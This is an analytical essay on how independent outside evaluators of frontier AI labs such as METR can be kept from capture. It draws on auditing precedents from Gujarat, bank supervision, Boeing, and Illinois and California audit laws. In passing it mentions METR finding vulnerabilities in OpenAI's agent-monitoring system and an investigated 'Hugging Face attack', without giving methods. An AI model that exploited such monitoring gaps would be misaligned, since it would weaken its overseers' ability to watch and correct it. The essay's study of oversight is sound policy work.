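McCandlish defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat reproduces. "We redacted a lot," he wrote, and he accepted that this made it harder for others to check METR's work. He said Anthropic had not revealed exactly what was driving the speed-up because the information was commercially sensitive and because publishing it could give other developers a roadmap for going faster, which would worsen the danger METR was worried about. He called this a trade-off that the company was still weighing, though he thought it had made the right choice. He also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis, including where the company stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy.

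The roadmap argument is persuasive for methods, because a list of the research tasks Claude does best, with the time each one saves, would be valuable to any competitor. It is less persuasive for the size of the effect. KSL reports that redactions also kept METR from giving more detailed estimates of the acceleration. Those estimates would reveal much less than a description of methods, though a rival might learn from them how much to spend on automating its own research. Anthropic was also preparing to go public, so it had ordinary business reasons for caution. Nobody outside Anthropic and METR can check these explanations against the deleted passages.

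The redactions make the report much less useful to a reader who already distrusts METR. Someone who suspects the true figure was 1.3 or 3 can't check the calculation.

### What METR leaves out

METR has also held things back by its own choice. It admitted leaving unflattering claims out of its Frontier Risk Report in May. METR and Redwood were franker about their review of the Hugging Face attack. They said they did not want to deter developers from calling in outsiders after serious incidents, and that this concern had shaped how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. They changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings and said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions of non-public information, nothing important to their conclusions had been removed.

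METR did this work unpaid, but it still risked not being invited back. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so.

The review suggests that METR could still be stubborn. The two groups had planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but they found gaps in the data and ended up spending six days there over three trips. OpenAI produced a more complete set of transcripts only on the last trip. An evaluator that only wanted to please OpenAI could have written the report after two days. But OpenAI's first set of records was incomplete, and METR found this out only because it looked closely.

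These admissions are compatible with METR's harsh criticism of Anthropic. An evaluator may publish its central findings, however awkward, and drop minor criticisms to keep the relationship pleasant. But METR alone decides which criticisms are minor, and it does so while wanting to be invited back. The admissions suggest a bias towards whichever lab grants access. Someone with access to METR's drafts could check whether the dropped claims really were minor, and whether METR dropped more of them for Anthropic than for OpenAI.

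### The dismissals at OpenAI

A lab can also control what evaluators learn by controlling its own employees. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) says two of the three had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR.

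Two of them said that OpenAI had mentioned their dealings with evaluators when it dismissed them. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him over how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. Balesni said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked company secrets, which he denied.

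Korbak and Balesni say OpenAI blamed their dismissals on their contact with METR, but neither accepted this as the real reason. Korbak believed OpenAI had fired him for warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think, and Balesni called the dismissals pretextual. All three had recently voiced alarm in public.

OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints a statement from the company's research leaders, who wrote that an investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers described in their open letter. The leaders denied that the firings had anything to do with raising safety concerns and said they would not discuss individual cases further.

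That denial is compatible with the researchers' account of what OpenAI told them. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, reported from unnamed sources that OpenAI believed the three had shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. The two sides therefore seem to agree that contact with outsiders came up, but disagree about whether anyone shared confidential information and whether that was the real reason for the firings. Comparing the messages with the written rules on what Korbak could share with METR would go far towards settling the dispute. OpenAI may have good legal reasons not to publish the messages, but until it does, outsiders have to decide whose account to trust.

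The effect on evaluators could be bad even if OpenAI is entirely right. An employee who doesn't know which conversation led to Korbak losing his job will probably say less to the next visitor. METR's request for private interviews matters for this reason. Anthropic's written permission for staff to talk to the embedded team is an advantage because it tells employees beforehand what they may discuss, although it hasn't yet been tested by an employee saying something the company would rather have kept quiet.

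Korbak and Balesni also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. On 22 October, three weeks after the dismissals, METR published the results of its exercise against OpenAI's monitoring system, including new vulnerabilities. OpenAI had therefore not stopped METR from publishing critical work. But this is weak evidence about their relationship since the dismissals, because the three weeks of testing may have taken place before them.

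### OpenAI's contracts with assessors

OpenAI said on 9 October that it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors and would announce the details within weeks. It had already told Reuters that it did not want the right to approve the full text of their reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

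On paper, OpenAI's terms give assessors a little less than METR has at Anthropic, where the embedded team may also say whether it thinks redactions were justified. The meaning of "confidential" matters more. Reuters saw one contract, of a kind the labs already use with some evaluators, that can bar a firm from publishing confidential information without the lab's consent. If a lab may decide after reading a draft that an awkward fact is confidential, it can block publication of that fact. Fixing the categories of confidential information in advance, as METR's agreement with Anthropic does, makes this harder. For OpenAI's promise of "editorial independence" to mean much, its contracts would also need fixed categories, along with a rule protecting employees who answer an assessor's questions.

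### The White House accord

In late September President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document with four safety measures, including a pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary, though Trump has called it "morally binding". It does not specify how the reviews should be done.

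Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators on 12 September, more than two weeks before the accord was signed. This counts against Clubic's suggestion that the accord supports the idea that Anthropic let evaluators in under pressure. The accord could matter more for labs that had made no such promise, if only because a journalist can now ask each signatory to name its evaluator.

The pledge's wording doesn't distinguish between auditors and evaluators, although an auditor normally follows a set standard and rules on independence, and an evaluator may have neither. A lab could plausibly claim to have kept the pledge by hiring someone on the terms of Anthropic's lowest tier, who sees only what the lab chooses to show and publishes only with its permission.

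## Ways to keep auditors and officials independent

A lab that picks its own auditor, as the White House accord allows, can pick a lenient one. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat also picked their own auditors for years, and an experiment there is the best evidence of what changes when they no longer can.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 Gujarat has required yearly audits of the factories most likely to pollute. An audit firm visits three times a year, measures what the factory releases into the air and water, and reports to the state's pollution regulator. Under the original system the factory chose and paid the firm. The rules were strict on paper. The regulator had to recertify each audit team every two years, a firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and an auditor who filed a false report could lose its certificate.

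Hardly anyone trusted the audit results, and the regulator did little with the reports because it assumed they were wrong. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but an honest one cost around 40,000 to carry out at a typical textile plant, so many auditors can't have taken all the measurements. An audit firm known for leniency could also expect more customers.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test an alternative in 2009 and 2010. They took all 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly put about half of them under a new system, which made four changes:

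1. A random draw assigned each plant an auditor, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the engineers' earned more. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

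Under the old system, auditors falsely reported a plant's pollution as below the legal limit in 29% of readings, often only just below it. Auditors under the new system were 23 percentage points less likely to do this, a fall of about 80%. The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a unit based on how much readings normally vary), and the dirtiest plants, which risked the harshest penalties, improved most.

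Some audit firms in Gujarat worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully on plants assigned by the draw than on plants that had hired them. The improvement therefore didn't come from finding more honest people. The same auditors behaved differently depending on who could hire and drop them, yet much of the argument about METR concerns its staff's friends and former jobs. The labs don't pay METR for its assessments, but they can stop inviting it.

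The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Duflo and colleagues think the changes depend on one another. Repeat checks do little if a plant can reward a lenient auditor with another contract, and random assignment does little if the fee is too low to pay for real measurements. They also have some evidence, though not from the random comparison, that the accuracy bonus helped separately. About 30% of the plants in both groups filed no audit report in a typical year, a problem the new system didn't address. The researchers raised the money for the central fund themselves, so the results don't show whether an industry would accept a levy.

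Copying the system for AI would be difficult in other ways. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, while only a handful of organisations can test a frontier model. Some AI audits would also be harder to check. Two engineers can measure the same chimney and compare numbers, and a second evaluator could likewise catch an invented test score, but two careful evaluators might honestly disagree about whether a lab's safety argument was convincing. Gujarat's auditors also arranged their visits beforehand, so a plant could run its filters properly for the day. Similarly, a lab could give evaluators a safer version of a model than the one it uses.

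Gujarat's regulator nevertheless adopted random assignment in 2015. Research on credit ratings reviewed by Duflo and colleagues also suggests that who pays a rating agency affects its ratings. One study compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. Their ratings differed more when the first agency probably had more business to lose.

### Examiners inside banks

Amodei compares embedded evaluators with the supervisors who work inside large banks. In the United States these resident examiners work for a regulator, usually the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency or a regional Federal Reserve bank. The regulator chooses and pays them, and generally reassigns the examiner in charge at a large bank after about five years. A bank can't send them away, and obstructing them is a crime. If they find a serious problem, the regulator can order the bank to fix it,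 fine the bank or remove its managers. For a year after leaving the regulator, a senior examiner may not take a job at a bank she recently supervised.

METR's team at Anthropic has none of these legal powers, but unlike bank examiners, it may publish what it finds, subject to limited redactions. American rules keep bank examination reports confidential, so an examiner who thinks her superiors have ignored a danger has no lawful way to tell the public what is in the report.

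Jacob Krell questioned METR's workload in Global Security Mag, saying the comparison with banks "works against" Anthropic because large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. The New York Times reported in 2012 that JPMorgan Chase had about 110 examiners, roughly 40 from the New York Fed and 70 from the Comptroller's office. But JPMorgan had some 260,000 employees, or about 2,400 for each examiner. At that ratio, METR's six people would cover a company with about 14,000 staff, so by this crude measure the team is not obviously too small for Anthropic.

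Having many examiners did not help much at JPMorgan, since none of them sat in the investment office whose trades lost the bank about $6 billion that year.

### The New York Fed and Goldman Sachs

After the 2008 crisis, William Dudley, the president of the New York Fed, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much. Beim's 2009 report described examiners who were afraid to contradict their superiors and who watered down their findings to reach a consensus. Examiners also deferred to the banks, and one manager told Beim, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." They deferred partly because they thought they needed the banks' goodwill to get information that the law entitled them to.

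The New York Fed hired new examiners, including the lawyer Carmen Segarra, who joined its team at Goldman Sachs in late 2011. She concluded that Goldman had no adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest. Her superiors disagreed and pressed her to change her finding. She refused, and the New York Fed dismissed her in May 2012, after seven months. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, and ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* made the recordings public in 2014.

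In one recording, New York Fed examiners discuss a deal between Goldman and the Spanish bank Santander that their team leader had called "legal but shady". They had planned to press Goldman about it but raised it only gently. Afterwards, one of them worried that criticism might discourage Goldman from telling them about such deals in future. METR and Redwood Research gave a very similar reason for softening their report on the Hugging Face attack, although they had no legal right to OpenAI's records, while the examiners could demand Goldman's.

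The New York Fed said it had dismissed Segarra for poor performance. A court threw out her lawsuit without deciding whether she was right about Goldman. Her recordings come from someone with a grievance and cover a few months at one bank. They are still good evidence of deference, because listeners can hear it for themselves, but they don't show that Goldman caused it. The case suggests that a legal right to enter a lab would solve only part of METR's problem. Evaluators would also need managers who wanted to hear bad news and could not easily get rid of the person who brought it.

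### Boeing's own inspectors

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long lacked the staff to check every part of a new aircraft, so it lets some of Boeing's employees approve designs on its behalf. Boeing still pays these employees and decides whether to promote them. At the time of the 737 MAX crashes, an FAA office of about 45 people supervised about 1,500 of them.

The two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people after a flight-control system repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. A House committee reported in 2020 that some of Boeing's authorised employees had known of problems and failed to tell the FAA. In a 2012 simulator test, for example, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the system switched on by mistake, a delay that could have been catastrophic in flight. The committee also cited a 2016 Boeing survey of these employees,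 in which 39% of respondents had perceived possible undue pressure and 29% feared the consequences of reporting it.

Congress then required the FAA to approve each new person Boeing appoints to this work. But in 2024 an expert panel found that Boeing could still punish these employees when it set salaries and the order of layoffs.

METR's evaluators are in a better position than Boeing's in-house certifiers, since Anthropic does not set their pay. But if a government required approval for every powerful model and then found it had too few staff, it might repeat the Boeing arrangement by letting each lab's safety team certify the lab's models. Amodei wants an AI law modelled on aviation, and any such law should forbid this.

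### Audits in Illinois

On 6 July 2026, Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315, the first American law to require outside audits of frontier labs. The audits begin in 2028 and apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lets each lab choose the auditor it pays. The fee can't depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The audit report must name everyone who worked on the audit and disclose their conflicts of interest. These rules are sensible, but Gujarat's auditors also had rules, and a lab that dislikes its auditor can hire a different one the following year.

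The ban on financial interests would stop a lab from hiring an auditor that owns shares in that lab. It doesn't mention an auditor's donors, so Tallinn's Anthropic stake would not obviously disqualify METR. Accenture is a harder case because a court would have to decide whether a joint business that sells Claude gives Accenture a financial interest in Anthropic or only in its product.

The auditor checks whether the lab has obeyed the law and followed its own safety framework, but does not decide whether the framework is good enough. The lab must show the auditor all the material it reasonably needs, but may restrict the auditor's notes or forbid it to copy documents. The lab then publishes the report within 30 days, after removing trade secrets and information that could endanger security. The state's attorney general can ask to see the report, but the lab may redact that copy on the same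 grounds.

A lab that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. At its August rate of revenue, Anthropic earned $3 million in less than half an hour. The act sets no penalty for careless auditing, and no state body licenses auditors or can disqualify them. A federal law like Anthropic's October draft, which would have overridden state rules on third-party audits, could end the Illinois audits before the first one takes place.

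### California's verifiers and registry

California will supervise AI auditors under two bills that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, but it has not required any lab to hire an auditor.

SB 813 requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency will designate organisations that meet the criteria and must set up procedures for suspending those with serious conflicts of interest. A verifier may charge the company it assesses a market-rate fee, but must report each year on changes in its funding that affect its independence. Such reporting would be useful in METR's case. The office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary.

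Before setting the criteria, the agency must consult working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies and experts on AI safety. These people know the most about the subject, but critics also accuse them of writing rules for themselves. The agency must report the groups' findings to the legislature, so outsiders will be able to compare them with the criteria it adopts. The bill's origins are also public, since the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names an outside organisation, Fathom, as the bill's source.

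The other law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors by 2029. After that, only registered auditors may sell covered audits, and they can lose their registration if they break the rules. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that checks the controls a company needs to comply with state law. If AB 1405 uses the same definition, it won't apply to METR's voluntary reviews.

Before passing AB 1405, the legislature weakened its rule on auditors taking jobs with clients. A 2025 analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee describes a version that barred auditors from joining a client within 12 months of finishing its audit. The final version, summarised in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), forbids an auditor to seek or accept a job with the client only while she is taking part in the audit, so she could apply as soon as she finishes. This may matter because auditors could favour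 a client they hope to work for, as patent examiners favoured their future employers.

MLex (2026) expects the two laws to prepare the way for compulsory audits. California would then have a way to remove bad auditors, which Illinois lacks. But labs would still choose their own auditors unless the legislature changed that too.

Amodei's November principles would have the government license any outside testers. The table compares his proposal with the state laws and the older systems.

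| System | Who chooses | Who pays | Who licenses | Who can dismiss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The lab | The lab | Nobody | The lab |
| California SB 813 | The company, if it wants an assessment | Usually the company | A state agency | The company; the agency can end the designation |
| California AB 1405 | The company | The company | A state agency keeps a register | The company; the agency can remove the auditor from the register |
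| Amodei's licensed testers | Not settled in published accounts | Eventually a government or dedicated fund, if Anthropic gets its wish | The government | The government, by withdrawing the licence |
| Gujarat experiment | A random draw | A central fund | The state regulator | The regulator |
| Bank examiners | The regulator | The regulator | They are the regulator's own staff | The regulator |

Licensing would let the government exclude incompetent or dishonest testers, but a lab could still choose the most lenient licensed tester, which is how Gujarat's old system failed. Licensing would also give power to whoever issues the licences. That could be Anthropic's friends, as its critics imagine, but it could just as easily be an administration hostile to Anthropic that licenses only testers who share its hostility.

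### Comparing the remedies

No single rule deals with every threat to independence, and most of them make it harder to find people who can do the work.

| Remedy | Failure it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | A lab picks a lenient auditor | The draw may send someone with the wrong expertise |
| Industry levy | An auditor fears losing a client's fee | Officials must set the fee and resist pressure to cut it |
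| Government examiners | The evaluator has no legal power | Low salaries, and interference by politicians |
| Waiting periods between jobs | An auditor or official hopes the lab will hire her | Fewer good people apply |
| Bans on shareholdings | An auditor or official profits from her own decision | Former lab staff must sell their shares or stay away |
| Public disclosure | The public doesn't know about a tie | The bias remains, and some donors may stop giving |
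| Evaluators with different outlooks | Everyone involved shares the same assumptions | Slower work and more disputes |

Random assignment would help most with the problem Gujarat exposed, and it could work even in a small market. Suppose six organisations were qualified to inspect five labs. A draw every three years would stop the labs from choosing their evaluators, while giving each evaluator time to learn how its lab works. The draw would have to exclude any pairing with a serious conflict of interest, such as an evaluator whose senior staff had just left that lab. If the conflict rules were so strict that only one evaluator remained eligible for each lab, the assignment would no longer be random.

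A levy would be cheap for the labs. If each of the five had 20 inspectors at $400,000 each a year, the total would be $40 million. Anthropic could pay all of it with about 0.06% of its annual revenue. Illinois already charges large developers a "pro rata share" of the cost of running its law, so it could fund auditors the same way. But the act doesn't specify what the shares are proportional to. Five equal shares would be $8 million each, or 1.6% of revenue for a company that had just reached $500 million, so a fair levy would have to depend on a company's size.

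Government examiners would have the legal authority that METR lacks, but they would work for politicians. The Trump administration's removal of Collin Burns and its long quarrel with Anthropic are reasons to doubt that every president would let examiners treat the labs equally. A fixed term for the head examiner and a second set of inspectors would help.

American banking provides unusually good evidence for using two sets of examiners. State and federal regulators take turns examining many state-chartered banks on a fixed schedule, so researchers can compare how they judge the same bank. Sumit Agarwal and colleagues found in *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014) that federal examiners were almost twice as likely as state examiners to downgrade a bank's rating. They found no sign that state examiners' hopes of jobs in banking explained the gap, and attributed it partly to state regulators' greater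 concern for the local economy. If two evaluators took turns at each AI lab, a similar comparison might reveal a bias that neither had noticed in itself.

Waiting periods can protect confidential information as well as officials' judgement. In 2015 Goldman Sachs paid New York State $50 million because an employee who had come from the New York Fed had obtained confidential supervisory documents from a former colleague there. But a one-year waiting period is much harsher in AI than in banking. A bank examiner who can't join the bank she supervised has many others, while someone who has tested every leading lab's models might have to avoid them all.

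The simplest answer is to pay people during a cooling-off period. If five of METR's 25 technical staff left each year and METR paid each of them $275,000, roughly the highest pay on its 2024 tax filing, the cost would be about $1.4 million a year, or 2% of the $71 million it recently raised. A government could do the same for its testers, though voters may dislike paying people not to work.

Bans on shareholdings are easier to justify. Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, the field would probably lose few experts if a rule required the company's former employees to sell their shares before evaluating it. For people with shares in private labs, a regulator could tie the deadline to the company's next share sale and bar them from work involving that lab until then.

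Disclosing a conflict of interest is easy, but people often expect too much of it. In an experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005), volunteers guessed the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. When they had to reveal this, they exaggerated more, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The volunteers did not correct for this enough. Disclosure is more useful to a regulator or journalist who can compare many decisions than to a reader with one report and no way to check it.

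None of these rules would satisfy a critic who thinks the whole field exaggerates the danger. An evaluator who owns no shares and wants no job at a lab can still agree with Anthropic's view of AI because she has spent her career among people who hold it. Beim advised the New York Fed to hire people who would speak up, even if they were disruptive. A government could go further and give the same evidence to two teams, one led by someone sceptical of catastrophic risk, and let each publish its conclusions. If the sceptics agreed that a model had failed a test, Sacks would find the result harder to dismiss. But officials might start choosing people for their opinions and stop caring whether they could do the tests.

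A legislature that wants to start with one change should stop labs from choosing their own auditors. The best addition would be repeating a random sample of the tests, because this needs few extra staff and gives even a friendly evaluator a reason to be careful. Strict bans on past and future jobs can wait until there are more evaluators, as long as nobody evaluates a lab they have just left or are talking to about a job.

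### Relying on the courts

Sacks would rather depend on product liability, which helps guard against capture. A lab might spend years getting to know the few officials at an AI agency, but it can't know which judge and jury will hear a future lawsuit. Courts can also force a company to hand over its emails, which are often the only way to learn what it intended. And liability doesn't require officials to know in advance which precautions work, since a lab that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to find out for itself.

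Insurance could solve the problem of who chooses the auditor, because an insurer that would have to pay for a disaster has a strong reason to hire a strict auditor. But insurers may not want to cover AI risks. In 2025, several large insurers asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from ordinary policies.

Liability's main weakness is that a company can't pay more than it has. American regulators value a prevented death at roughly $13 million. At that rate, Anthropic's value at flotation, $1.5 trillion, would cover about 115,000 deaths, and a pandemic could kill many times that many. A start-up worth $1 billion could cover only about 77. So liability gives the richest labs a strong reason to prevent most accidents but a much weaker reason to prevent the worst ones, and it restrains small companies least. Liability also depends on proving which model caused the harm, which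 may be impossible if a terrorist used an open model on his own computer.

The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed a partial remedy. Courts would award extra damages after a small accident if the lab had risked a much larger one, and labs would have to carry insurance. Labs would then pay for some of the danger before a catastrophe happened. The proposal would still require an accident that someone could sue over, and a jury able to estimate how much worse the accident might have been.

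Audits and lawsuits can also work together, as long as passing an audit does not protect a lab in court. An early version of SB 813 nearly offered that protection. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that courts would have presumed a developer had taken reasonable care if an approved private body had certified its model, unless the injured person proved otherwise. A lenient certificate would then have been very valuable to a lab. Under the final law, an audit is relevant to such a case but does not decide it, so a jury can still consider who chose and paid the auditor.
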